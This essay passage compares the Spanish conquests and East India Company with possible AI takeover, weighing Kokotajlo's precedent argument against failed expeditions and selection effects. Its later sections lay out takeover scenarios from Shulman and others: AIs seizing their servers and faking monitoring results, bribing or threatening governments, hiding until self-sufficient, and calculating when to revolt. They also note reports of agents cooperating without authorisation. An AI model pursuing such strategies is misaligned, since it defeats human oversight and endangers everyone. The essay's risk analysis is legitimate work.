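Other people's failures helped Cortés to recover. The governor of Cuba, not knowing that Narváez had lost, sent him men and supplies, and Cortés's officers on the coast captured the ships as they arrived. The governor of Jamaica, Francisco de Garay, was trying to found a colony at Pánuco, farther up the coast. The local people drove his settlers out, and the survivors joined Cortés, as did the crews of ships that Garay had sent to help them. Cortés gained about 150 men and 20 horses in the second half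 of 1520 from these arrivals and from a merchant ship whose cargo he bought. That was about one new man for every three Spaniards who had survived the retreat.

Cortés deserves some credit for winning over men who had come to oppose him or to work for a rival, but he had not planned for them to come. Pizarro's record was just as uneven. His first voyage south from Panama, in 1524, failed. On the second, most of his men went home and left him on an island with about thirteen companions. In 1537 Almagro relieved the Spaniards in Cuzco because he wanted the city for himself, and promptly arrested two of Pizarro's brothers.

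In *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall goes much further in denying that Cortés was skilful. In HistoryNet's review, the book's Cortés controls nothing and nobody, and his victories come from other captains, smallpox and native allies. Not Even Past reads the book similarly, calling Cortés and his captains "puppets" even in their massacres. Kirkus Reviews, however, finds in the same book a leader who skilfully worked his alliances. The claim that Cortés controlled nothing is too strong, since he defeated Narváez without Tlaxcalan help and kept rival allies together during the siege. It is fairer to say that he handled people well at several dangerous moments, some of which he had helped to create.

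### The predictions about Prescott

The table lists the predictions that Kokotajlo made before reading Prescott's history, with the verdicts he gave afterwards.

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Yes |
| Cortés had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes |
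| The book would contain evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Between ambiguous and no |
| Cortés knew more than Aztec leaders about earlier contacts between Europeans and Americans | 90% | Probably true, but less so than he had thought |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
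| In Mexico, armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No, horses came first |
| Disease helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of native troops and starting a civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro designed his strategy to learn from Cortés | 90% | Yes |
| The Incas knew at most vaguely what had happened to the Aztecs | 90% | Yes, they knew nothing |
| Inca rulers made at least three serious mistakes that knowledge of Mexico would have prevented | None given | Yes |

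The prediction closest to premise 3 concerns diplomatic cunning, and he could not settle it. He listed several Aztec mistakes, which were failing to foresee the kidnapping of Moctezuma, not attacking Cortés on the causeways as he entered the city, trying to capture Spaniards for sacrifice instead of killing them in battle, and prophesying that the Spaniards would soon be gone, since the prophecy failed. But he could not tell how unreasonable these decisions had been at the time, and he saw that it would be unfair to expect the Aztecs to make no mistakes.

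The predictions about information did better. The three Inca mistakes he meant were letting Pizarro pass their defences, walking unarmed into his ambush, and obeying Atahualpa after Pizarro captured him. A ruler who knew what had happened to Moctezuma might well have avoided the first two. It is less clear that this knowledge would have prevented the third, because Atahualpa's generals had no agreed successor to obey instead.

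Kokotajlo counted the prediction about Pizarro's strategy as correct partly because Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand. The two men were in Spain at the same time in the late 1520s, but no record of what they said survives. Pizarro could also have learned to seize rulers from thirty years of Spanish practice in the Caribbean and Panama, so the resemblance between Cajamarca and Tenochtitlan is weaker evidence that he copied Cortés than it looks.

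The terms "serious mistakes" and "cunning" are so loose that a different judge could have scored several of the predictions differently. The reader who objected to the age of Prescott's book added that historians of that time did not reflect on their own point of view, and he recommended Restall's *Seven Myths* and other recent works. Kokotajlo replied that these seemed more tendentious than Prescott, who was at least trying mainly to recount events. The reader answered that any account has to select some events and emphasise them.

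Prescott wrote about the conquest largely through its commanders, which tends to make their decisions look important. Historians have since moved away from that approach. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) describes Restall's view of the conquistadors as free agents rather than a small group led by great men on the Crown's behalf. A self-scored test based on Prescott was therefore likely to favour cunning. Kokotajlo still marked that prediction "unclear", which counts somewhat against premise 3.

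### How many expeditions failed

In his post, Kokotajlo denied that he had cherry-picked his cases. He argued that the conquistadors attacked the two largest empires in the Americas and took both, rather than succeeding a few times in many attempts. He also argued that there was only one Indian Ocean, so the Portuguese could not have failed in others like it. Four months later, when asked about failed conquistadors after a talk he gave, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

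That guess is reasonable for the large expeditions but hard to reconcile with the post. The better-known failures alone come to about ten by the early 1540s. Alonso de Ojeda and Diego de Nicuesa lost most of their men on the Caribbean coast in 1509–10. Juan Ponce de León died of a wound he received in Florida in 1521. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón took about 600 people to the Atlantic coast of North America in 1526, and roughly 150 came back. Pedro de Mendoza's settlers starved at Buenos Aires after 1536. Francisco Vázquez de Coronado searched the American south-west from 1540 to 1542 for rich cities that did not exist. The others were the expeditions of Narváez and De Soto and the first two attempts on Yucatán.

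Many of these men did starve, but often because native people attacked them, withheld food or moved away. The table below gives more detail on some of the failures and adds three from Asia. Several of the numbers are rough, especially those for the Dutch.

| Leader, place and date | Force | Local allies | Central ruler to seize? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 men and 40 horses inland | None | No | Only four of the men who marched inland reached Mexico |
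| De Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | More than 600 men, about 220 horses | A few chiefs, for short local wars | No | De Soto died in 1542; about half his men reached Mexico |
| Valdivia, southern Chile, 1550–53 | About 200 Spaniards at first | Native auxiliaries from farther north | No | The Mapuche killed him, and later drove the settlers out |
| The Montejos, Yucatán, 1527–47 | A few hundred Spaniards at a time | Few at first; the Xiu from 1542 | No, about sixteen separate provinces | Two failures, then control of the north |
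| Blas Ruiz and Diogo Veloso, Cambodia, 1596–99 | About 120 Spaniards, with Japanese and Filipinos | A claimant to the throne | Yes | They put a king on the throne, but died in a massacre in 1599 |
| East India Company against the Mughals, 1686–90 | About 1,000 soldiers planned, with warships | None of importance | Yes, but far out of reach | The Company paid a fine and asked for pardon |
| Dutch East India Company, Colachel, 1741 | Perhaps a few hundred men | Rivals of Travancore | Yes | The Dutch force surrendered |

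### De Soto and Valdivia

De Soto is the best test of skill, because he had been one of Pizarro's leading captains and had received a large share of Atahualpa's ransom. He landed in Florida with more than three times as many men and horses as Pizarro had taken to Cajamarca. When he entered a chiefdom, he used Pizarro's method of seizing the leader, then demanded food and porters in exchange for the leader's safety.

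The method worked for a few days' march at a time, because a chief's authority ended at the border of his land and De Soto then had to find another chief. He also won local allies, and in 1541 the chief of Casqui, west of the Mississippi, joined him in attacking a neighbour, Pacaha. But the victory gave De Soto only one more small territory, whereas Tlaxcala's help gave Cortés a chance to take an empire. Kokotajlo's snowball model fits this region badly, because one success did very little to help the next.

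De Soto's hostages could also use his method against him. In October 1540 a captive chief, Tascalusa, led him to the fortified town of Mabila, where thousands of warriors were waiting. The Spaniards won, but about 20 of them died, most of the rest were wounded, and a fire destroyed nearly all their baggage. De Soto knew that ships were bringing supplies to the coast, but he turned inland, apparently because he feared that his men would desert. Turning inland was his own error, so the lack of an empire to capture does not explain the whole failure. Still, the Spaniards found no city or treasury that a better commander could have captured.

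Pedro de Valdivia, who had served Pizarro in the civil war against Almagro, marched south to Chile in 1540 and founded Santiago the next year. An attack burned the new town, but he held central Chile, part of which the Incas had ruled. The Incas had failed to conquer the Mapuche, who lived farther south in small, independent communities and chose war leaders when they needed them. Valdivia founded several towns among them from 1550. In December 1553 the Mapuche destroyed his party of about 50 Spaniards at Tucapel and killed him.

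The Mapuche leader Lautaro had been Valdivia's groom and had seen how horses tired. He sent his men into battle in successive groups so that the Spaniards had to fight without rest. The Spaniards killed Lautaro in 1557 and executed another leader, Caupolicán, the following year, but the Mapuche chose new leaders and went on fighting, whereas capturing Atahualpa at Cajamarca had been enough to stop the Inca army.

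In 1598 the Mapuche killed another governor of Chile, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who as a young captain had captured Tupac Amaru, the last Inca ruler. Within six years the Spaniards had lost all their towns on the mainland south of the Biobío River. The Crown then paid for a standing army in Chile, so a lack of effort does not explain the failure. The Spaniards could win battles but found no ruler or tribute system through which to control the country.

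A society without a central ruler was hard to conquer partly because no one could surrender for everyone. It also had no large stores of food or tribute for a newcomer to take over, and no resentful subjects to recruit, although it often had hostile neighbours. One reader of Kokotajlo's post likewise called the Maya more fragmented than the Aztecs and therefore more resilient.

Jiménez de Quesada's first expedition was an exception to the rule. In Restall and Fernández-Armesto's account, the Muisca of highland Colombia had no empire like those of the Aztecs or Incas. About 800 Spaniards set out to find a route inland, and disease and hunger killed roughly three-quarters of them on the way. The 197 who arrived lived among the Muisca for two years without losing a man in battle. Jiménez de Quesada set the chiefs against one another, captured and tortured some of them, and lived on food their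 people supplied.

The Muisca were settled farmers who already paid tribute to their chiefs, so a newcomer could take over several small governments instead of one large one. The third attempt on Yucatán succeeded in a similar way. The Xiu family, which ruled one province and had a bloody feud with the neighbouring Cocom, joined the Spaniards in 1542. So the important difference between the Muisca and the Mapuche may be whether people were used to paying tribute to a lord, rather than whether one lord ruled them all.

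### Three failures in Asia

The Asian cases show that a central ruler was not enough to make a conquest easy. In Cambodia, Blas Ruiz, a Spaniard, and Diogo Veloso, a Portuguese, had served a king whom the Siamese drove out in 1594. They persuaded the Spanish governor in Manila to send an expedition. In 1596, while its commander's ship was still at sea, they attacked the new king's palace at night with a few dozen men and killed him. The commander disapproved when he arrived and took most of the force away. Ruiz and Veloso then found the old king's son in Laos and helped put him on the throne, and he rewarded them with provinces to govern.

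Like Pizarro, they had now removed a ruler and had a grateful successor in his place. But the new king also relied on Malay and Cham soldiers, who had their own leaders and ambitions. Storms scattered a second fleet from Manila, and in 1599 the Malays and Chams killed Ruiz, Veloso and nearly all the other Europeans in the capital. If their reinforcements had arrived, as Pizarro's did, Ruiz and Veloso might have lasted longer, but Cambodia's neighbours, who knew about Europeans and their guns, were also competing to control its throne.

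The Company's defeat by the Mughals shows how much conquest depended on timing. In the late 1680s the emperor Aurangzeb was completing his conquest of the Deccan sultanates in the south. His governors drove the Company from its posts in Bengal, and a Mughal admiral occupied most of Bombay. The Company had no usable ally and no chance of reaching the emperor. By the time it conquered Bengal, about seventy years later, the Mughal Empire had broken up.

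The Dutch supported local rulers in south-west India against Marthanda Varma, the king of Travancore. In 1741 his army surrounded a Dutch landing force at Colachel, on the coast, and forced it to surrender. One of the prisoners, Eustachius de Lannoy, entered the king's service and spent more than thirty years training his army in European methods. The Dutch had allies with good reasons to fight, because Marthanda Varma was conquering his neighbours, but they still lost to a strong ruler with secure control of his own state.

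### Skill and the selection effect

The seven expeditions in the table were chosen because they failed or took several attempts, so they cannot show how often small forces failed or prove that a central ruler makes success more likely. Many smaller parties probably disappeared without leaving any record. The cases also differ in ways that may matter more than politics. Florida and Chile offered much less treasure than Peru, so they attracted fewer reinforcements. In Asia, the defenders already had guns and horses.

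Stories about the winners have a similar problem. Kokotajlo predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be other cases like theirs, then found Albuquerque in a search that he said took about twenty minutes. His prediction came true, but he was searching for successes, and a search for failures would have found De Soto just as quickly.

Suppose 40 expeditions set out, 30 of them seize a local ruler, and one in five succeeds whether or not it seizes anyone. Eight succeed, and six of those have seized a ruler. A historian who studies only the eight winners will probably conclude that seizing rulers wins empires, although in this example it makes no difference. Judging a method by its famous successes and forgetting its failures produces this selection effect. De Soto repeatedly seized rulers and still failed, but few people cite him as evidence about the method.

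Selection can also make luck look like skill. If 32 equally able leaders each face five crises, with an even chance of surviving each one, on average one leader will survive all five, and his story will look like five good decisions in a row. Cortés survived at least five crises. Kokotajlo said he vaguely worried that the conquistadors had just been lucky and that some selection effect explained their fame. He did not find this plausible, though he said they seemed very lucky when he read their stories.

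He was right to reject pure luck as the explanation. If each expedition had only one chance in a thousand, two conquered empires would imply about two thousand attempts, and there were nowhere near that many. Two great successes and ten or twenty failures suggest a chance closer to one in ten, and higher for an expedition that found an empire with a disputed throne or angry subjects. This rough estimate is consistent with both luck and real advantages playing a part.

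In the same discussion, Kokotajlo said he wanted to look at attempts to rank generals by "wins above replacement". This baseball statistic estimates how many more games a team wins with a player than with an ordinary substitute. For Cortés and Pizarro, the closest substitutes are De Soto, Valdivia and Narváez, who had similar weapons and training. At least two of them had conquered elsewhere. Their failures suggest that Cortés and Pizarro owed their success more to where they went than to greater skill. The comparison would be stronger if De Soto had also led his own expedition against an empire, since Mexico might have defeated him too.

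The reports that conquistadors sent the king in the hope of rewards make the problem worse. As Restall and Fernández-Armesto explain, these reports stressed individual deeds over collective effort, belittled rivals and left out most of the African and native participants. The conquistadors who wrote them had also grown up on novels of chivalry, in which a hero overcomes bad luck and monsters and ends up ruling a kingdom. Jiménez de Quesada complained that Cortés and Pizarro had won more fame for provinces no better or richer than his. By the time he reached the Spanish court in the 1540s, others had already published the main story of the conquests, and he had little part in it.

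## Would an AI be in the same position?

De Soto had much the same weapons and training as Pizarro, but he landed in Florida, where there was no empire to take. Premise 4 of the precedent argument assumes that humanity today is more like Mexico, Peru or India than like Florida, and that an AI could have an edge at least as large as the conquerors had. The comparison depends on five similarities. Like the conquerors, an AI would need something to offer allies, divisions to exploit and better information than its opponents. Rivalry with other AIs would have to harm it no more than the Spaniards' rivalries harmed them. It would also have to survive even though its opponents could attack its base.

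### What an AI could offer

Tlaxcala joined Cortés to defeat the Aztecs, and Hyderabad paid the Company for protection from the Marathas. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman described what an AI might offer a human ally instead. In his scenario, AIs have taken control of the servers they run on, so their overseers can no longer trust the programs that monitor them. The AIs approach a government that has fallen behind in the technology, such as North Korea's, or a great power competing with the leader. They supply technology that would let the government catch up, in return for workers, robots and server farms that the AIs would control. Some of the benefits would come at once, so the government could check that they were real.

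The AIs would accompany the offer with threats. Shulman thought that AIs able to design a deadly pandemic could deter governments much as a nuclear power does, and could spare those who surrendered. They might also threaten individual leaders after hacking systems to learn their movements. He cited an OpenAI employee, evidently Kokotajlo, who had drawn analogies with the conquistadors. Shulman thought these analogies made it more plausible that human factions looking after themselves would carry out much of the subjugation of humanity.

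Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help AIs build robot armies, although he thought an AI might pass itself off as a criminal gang. Shulman answered that each government would have to worry about others accepting the deal, which would put it in much the same position as Cortés's later allies.

A simpler objection is that people can get what AI offers without giving up power. A government that wants better software can buy it from a company or train its own model, whereas the Tlaxcalans could not hire 300 Spaniards and dismiss them afterwards. A rogue AI would have to compete with obedient AIs that do similar work for a fee.

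This objection is weaker for the most advanced systems, which some governments may not be able to buy. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the United States limits China's access to the best AI chips, and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the limits would continue. A government in that position has more reason to consider a bargain with Shulman's AIs, but it also has fewer chips for them to run on, so it may have less to offer in return.

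Buying a service can also shift power gradually. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares the East India Company, which began as a trading firm, with AI systems that people introduce to manage logistics, trade or finance. Control could pass to these systems without a coup if a society came to depend on them for information and enforcement. If an AI company's customer can choose among several suppliers and still has people who can do the work, it is safer than the Nizam of Hyderabad was.

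Human allies would probably have less bargaining power after a takeover than Tlaxcala did. The Spaniards still needed native farmers and soldiers long after 1521. Patel pointed out that colonisers usually preserve a population because much of a territory's value lies in its people, whereas AIs may have no such reason. Once robots could do that work, the allies would have nothing left to withhold. Shulman thought that AIs might keep a promise of good treatment because it would take few of their resources, but people would find it hard to know in advance whether they would keep it.

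In his 2024 essay on Cortés, James Miller suggested that AIs might keep promises to gain a reputation for honesty, and noted that the Spaniards gave their allies substantial long-term benefits. But the Spaniards also broke their treaties with Tlaxcala, and a reputation for honesty is useful only while there are others left to deal with. A well-informed government should expect an AI that took over to demand more than any human rival does, and should refuse the AI's offer unless the government is already under threat or believes the AI will win anyway.

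Shulman also thought that an AI might need few allies. He recalled that in the opening battles of the two Iraq wars, American forces destroyed about a hundred times what they lost, partly because their weapons were accurate. An AI could similarly improve an ally's targeting, and might find the hidden submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends. One or two states could then become too dangerous to attack. Such a takeover would differ from that of Cortés, who needed tens of thousands of local warriors because his weapons could not replace them.

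### Can AI systems win people over?

Shulman assumed that an AI could argue and negotiate better than the best human politicians. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that assumption in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of a control group who chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

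| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

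The last row comes from a second experiment. The debaters included four world champions, and the best performer could win £1,000. For coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved by too little to distinguish from chance.

The AI seems to have won mainly by giving more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

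These are strong results about short text conversations, but recruiting a lasting ally is a different task. In the opinion experiments, the AI argued for positions that people had chosen, and nobody in the conversation argued the other side. Participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and giving to a well-known charity is less risky than trusting the persuader with an army. Tlaxcala's lords debated for days among rivals who disagreed, and they had watched the Spaniards fight. Cortés negotiated with them through two interpreters, so what he could do for them probably mattered more than his eloquence.

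Shulman said that persuasion is not a "magic weapon", because people resist it, and he treated it as one tool among several. Patel's example of Lyndon Johnson resembles the alliance problem more than a 14-minute chat does. Johnson convinced Southern conservatives for decades that he was on their side. Their support helped him become president, and he then did the opposite of what they had expected. An AI would have to keep up a similar deception while its supposed allies watched what it did.

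### Rival states without an emperor

Humanity today is most like eighteenth-century India, where several armed states competed and none could command the rest. It has no emperor whose subjects want to escape tribute, as Mexico did, and no single throne for claimants to fight over, as Peru did. Whether an AI could exploit the divisions between today's states depends on whether any of them would side with it against a rival. No state has yet had to choose between a rival and a rogue AI, so the best available evidence is how rival states talk about AI now.

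In September 2026 the US president, Donald Trump, and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent described plans to discuss how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to preserve human control, and plans to report serious incidents directly. He did not say whether the channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

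Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Chinese state media reported that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. During the same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

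The members of the Indian confederacy of 1780 went much further and planned a joint war, but the Company still broke them up by making peace with one at a time. An AI able to make separate offers could probably break up a spoken understanding in the same way. The two governments do have one advantage, because they are talking before any AI has territory or an army, while the confederates were already at war with the Company.

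The United States and China can each fear that restraint will leave the other ahead, just as the confederates feared one another's success. Shulman thought that a country with a lead of a year or two could safely delay building automated armies, but that it would be more tempted to take risks as rivals caught up. An AI could exploit this existing distrust.

A second Cajamarca is unlikely because no one rules the whole world. Anyone who captured a president would gain at most one government, and most modern states have settled rules of succession. But the Spaniards failed in Florida and southern Chile because those societies had no large stores or tribute systems to seize. Modern states do have systems that could be seized, such as tax offices, power grids and computer networks, and their citizens are used to obeying officials they have never met.

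*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from Pizarro's example that a newcomer needs to capture only a few critical levers of power. It also cites the Bolsheviks, who in 1917 took over Petrograd's telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations. For AI, the corresponding levers would be communications, logistics and the systems that officials use to make decisions. In one of Shulman's scenarios, governments automate most of their military forces and then find that the machines do not obey. Those governments would themselves have built the kind of central point of control that Pizarro found in Peru.

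### What each side knows

The Incas knew nothing about the conquest of Mexico when Pizarro arrived. People today know about both conquests, and some of those building AI warn publicly about losing control of it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he added, in a passage quoted by VOA.

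Researchers can also examine an AI far more closely than Moctezuma's messengers could examine a Spaniard. They can copy a model, test the copies in invented situations and look for signs of deception in its internal workings. They can also retrain it, which Shulman considered a great obstacle to any AI conspiracy. Training makes a model produce more of whatever its evaluators reward, so if they reward evidence of hidden plans, training pushes the AI to expose its own. This was one reason he put the chance of a forcible takeover at only one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

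An AI might still know more about people than they knew about it. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including histories of conquest and proposals for controlling AI. Shulman expected an AI that was good at hacking to learn leaders' secrets as well. The tools for monitoring AI are software, so an AI that controlled the computers running them could make the results look reassuring. People would then be worse informed than the Mexica, who knew that strangers had landed.

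In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, the critic who debated epidemics with Kokotajlo, and his co-authors Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident that people can learn enough from experience. The essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. The essay points out that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely catch them plotting, and that developers have made the systems more obedient by finding problems and fixing them in the next version.

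Barnett and his co-authors expect this to continue because AIs will gain power gradually. Their example of intermediate power is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off like a simple tool but which could not easily take over the world either. They argue that if AIs spend long enough at that level, people will have time to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in a passage the essay quotes, that friendliness is weak evidence about a system that its makers trained to appear friendly.

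The conquests partly support that reply. In September 1519 Cortés repeatedly asked the Tlaxcalans for peace, and in 1521, when he needed them less, he hanged their general. His behaviour while he was weak was a poor guide to how he would behave later. A gradual increase in an AI's power would not necessarily help people either, since Mysore and the Marathas had decades to study the Company and still lost. People have a better chance if they can change an AI's aims while they study it, which no Indian ruler could do with the Company.

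### Would rival AIs revolt too soon?

The conquistadors won despite their quarrels, but their rivalry also affected when they attacked. In a 2024 essay, Miller stresses that Cortés was eager to conquer the Aztecs before another European did. Miller imagines several groups of AIs in the same position. Each grows stronger by waiting, but a rival might seize important data centres first. One might therefore strike before it was sure of winning, and people might defeat it, as the Aztecs nearly defeated Cortés. Miller also thinks that an AI in a hurry would need human collaborators more and be more likely to use terror.

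An AI could face this pressure even without foreign rivals. Shulman pointed out that some AIs might prefer an early takeover to waiting for a newer generation to replace them. *Can the AI afford to wait?* makes a similar argument about an AI that has learned to get high marks in training while hiding a goal of its own. If such an AI knows that waiting is risky, it may try to seize power while it is weaker than people would expect.

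A simple calculation shows when it makes sense for an AI to wait. Suppose it must first defeat humanity and then compete on equal terms with every other AI, and only one can win. Its overall chance of winning is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AIs. In the invented example below, it starts as the only AI and has a 1 per cent chance of defeating humanity.

| Yearly growth in its chance against humanity | Yearly growth in the number of AIs | Overall chance now | After 3 years | After 6 years |
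|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 50 per cent | 1 per cent | 2.4 per cent | 5.6 per cent |
| 50 per cent | Doubles | 1 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

The AI in the first row should wait, while the AI in the second does best to attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly lose. If many AIs were like the second, people would see a series of failed revolts and could strengthen their defences. Rival AIs might also inform on one another to win people's trust, or help people stop whichever AI was closest to winning.

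*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that classic accounts of AI risk assume a system that could take over very easily by many different routes. If takeover is harder, the AI faces more complicated trade-offs in deciding whether to try. The argument from precedent concerns this harder case, since its conclusion is that a modest edge would be enough. An AI with a modest edge could fail, and that risk might deter it from trying or lead it to act sooner.

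Early revolts may be uncommon. An AI may learn to judge its own chances and hide its aims before it learns how to take over, in which case it would wait until it was likely to win. Leading systems are also expensive to train, so many organisations may run copies of the same few models. These copies might share goals and have less reason to race one another, though even small differences in goals could matter to systems that pursued them single-mindedly.

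AIs with different goals might also agree to share what they gain. Kokotajlo expects something like this, and compares AIs to the European powers, which fought one another constantly but divided much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. He imagines a Native American arguing, disastrously wrongly, that the laws that kept peace among Europeans would protect his people too. Similarly, AIs might compete fiercely and still leave people out of any agreement they reached. In 2026 AI developers disclosed incidents in which agents acted together without authorisation, so some cooperation among AIs is already possible.

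Kokotajlo's comparison fits the division of Africa in the late nineteenth century better than India in the eighteenth. In India, the French helped the Company's opponents because they were Britain's rivals, though not enough to save them. Rivalry among AIs could likewise help people, but the conquests offer little reason to rely on it.

### Machines that people own

AIs differ most from the conquistadors in what they need to survive. The Spaniards in Mexico needed food and water, which they could often take by force, while an AI needs chips and electricity, which people own. Shulman accepted that this would make AIs vulnerable at first, because large server farms are easy to identify and attack.

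A large AI would also find it hard to hide on ordinary computers. Shulman's example was a model whose weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, take up 80 terabytes. A leading chip in 2023 had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so running the model would take 500 to 1,000 such chips. The AI could store copies of its weights on cheap disks, but it could not run them without the chips. It might transfer many of its abilities to a smaller model, as developers do in a process called distillation, but some abilities would be lost.

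An AI driven off its servers would need a refuge, as the Spaniards did when they fled Tenochtitlan in 1520. Shulman imagined a government offering the AI a server farm. That government would be as important to the AI as Tlaxcala, which took in the Spaniards, was to Cortés.

Shulman thought AIs would probably begin in secret for this reason. As long as everything seemed to be going well, people would keep building the server farms, chip factories and robots the AIs needed. Eventually the AIs might have facilities that could repair and reproduce themselves without human help. Shulman called that an extreme technological demand, because chipmaking now depends on huge supply chains. Until the AIs had such facilities, killing or cutting off the people who ran those supply chains would also harm the AIs.

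In his view, people could lose the contest much earlier, when they lost control of the software that supervises AI, and they might not notice for some time. This differs from Kokotajlo's point of no return, because people who could still destroy the servers would have a realistic chance of winning if they discovered the problem. Shulman acknowledged that the servers would still be vulnerable at that stage. The danger is that people would not know they needed to act, or would be too afraid of the consequences.

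People might also be unwilling to shut down a system they relied on. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares this with what happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out. The comparison is loose, because Altman had employees and investors who wanted him back, but an AI that had made itself useful to enough people might have defenders too.

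An AI that people own, train and equip is in some ways closer to the Company's sepoys than to the Company. The British survived the mutiny of 1857 partly because many other sepoys stayed loyal. For an AI that already runs part of a country's army or industry, a mutiny is a better comparison than conquest. It also suggests a different defence, which is to keep some forces that do not depend on the same AI.

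### Arguing from precedents

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* defends using historical cases like the conquistadors as evidence about AI, which a reader might doubt even after accepting all these similarities. In it, Miller observes that people easily dismiss the dangers of superintelligence because no such system has ever existed, so he matches each of thirteen possible dangers with cases in which a similar pattern has already caused harm. Besides the conquerors, his examples of takeover include the Normans in England, rabbits in Australia and the Manchu conquest of China, in which a Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help him fight rebels.

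A catalogue like this can show that a pattern is possible but not how often it occurs. Miller looked for harmful precedents, so his list has the same selection effect as a history of successful conquistadors. Some of his entries also partly count against the pattern. He includes Napoleon as a leader whom no ordinary group of rivals could match, but an enormous coalition eventually defeated him.

Barnett and his co-authors make a slightly different objection. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables, such as one about dragons that grow up and roast their owners, instead of evidence from real AI systems. Their essay does not discuss the conquests, which are much better evidence than a parable because they happened. But their main demand, that a theory about future AI should make predictions people can test on weaker systems now, applies to the precedent argument too. That argument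 would be more convincing if its supporters said what they expected to see first, such as AIs making and keeping secret agreements with people.

The essay is not neutral. It first appeared on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and opens by saying that critics think its authors' work will destroy the world. It also uses analogies of its own, including one to Microsoft and one to a colleague whose homemade cookies might be poisoned. One reader replied that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so a lack of examples today proves little. This is a fair point about the limits of current tests, but it gives no reason to think the conquests can supply the missing evidence.

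### Parliament and the Company

William Dalrymple's comparison with the East India Company is more hopeful. In an essay that DT Next published in 2026, he argues that large technology companies are acquiring some of the powers of states, much as the Company did, but that "States can master corporations". The essay also appeared in the New York Times, according to Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*.

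Britain took a long time to bring the Company under control. Parliament passed its first major law to do so in 1773. In 1788 it began the impeachment trial of Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal, but the prosecution lost seven years later. Parliament took over the Company's territories and army in 1858, after the great rebellion. Dalrymple blames the 85-year delay on the Company's influence in Parliament. He argues that in the meantime, Parliament's attempt to rescue the Company by letting it sell tea directly to America helped cause Britain to lose its colonies there.

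Dalrymple's modern examples suggest that states can act much faster when they want to. In 2020 the Chinese government stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial company worth more than $310 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. In the United States, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The president then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the company sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a security risk. Dalrymple notes that the US government used its power to remove a company's limits on violence, whereas Parliament had tried to restrain the East India Company's violence.

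Governments are also becoming part-owners of the industry. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, and that India may take a small one in Sarvam AI. Kalash thinks such stakes could let the public share in the profits and make the companies more legitimate. They could also make governments less willing to restrain companies they profit from. Many British members of Parliament held stock in the East India Company, and their holdings did not speed up its reform.

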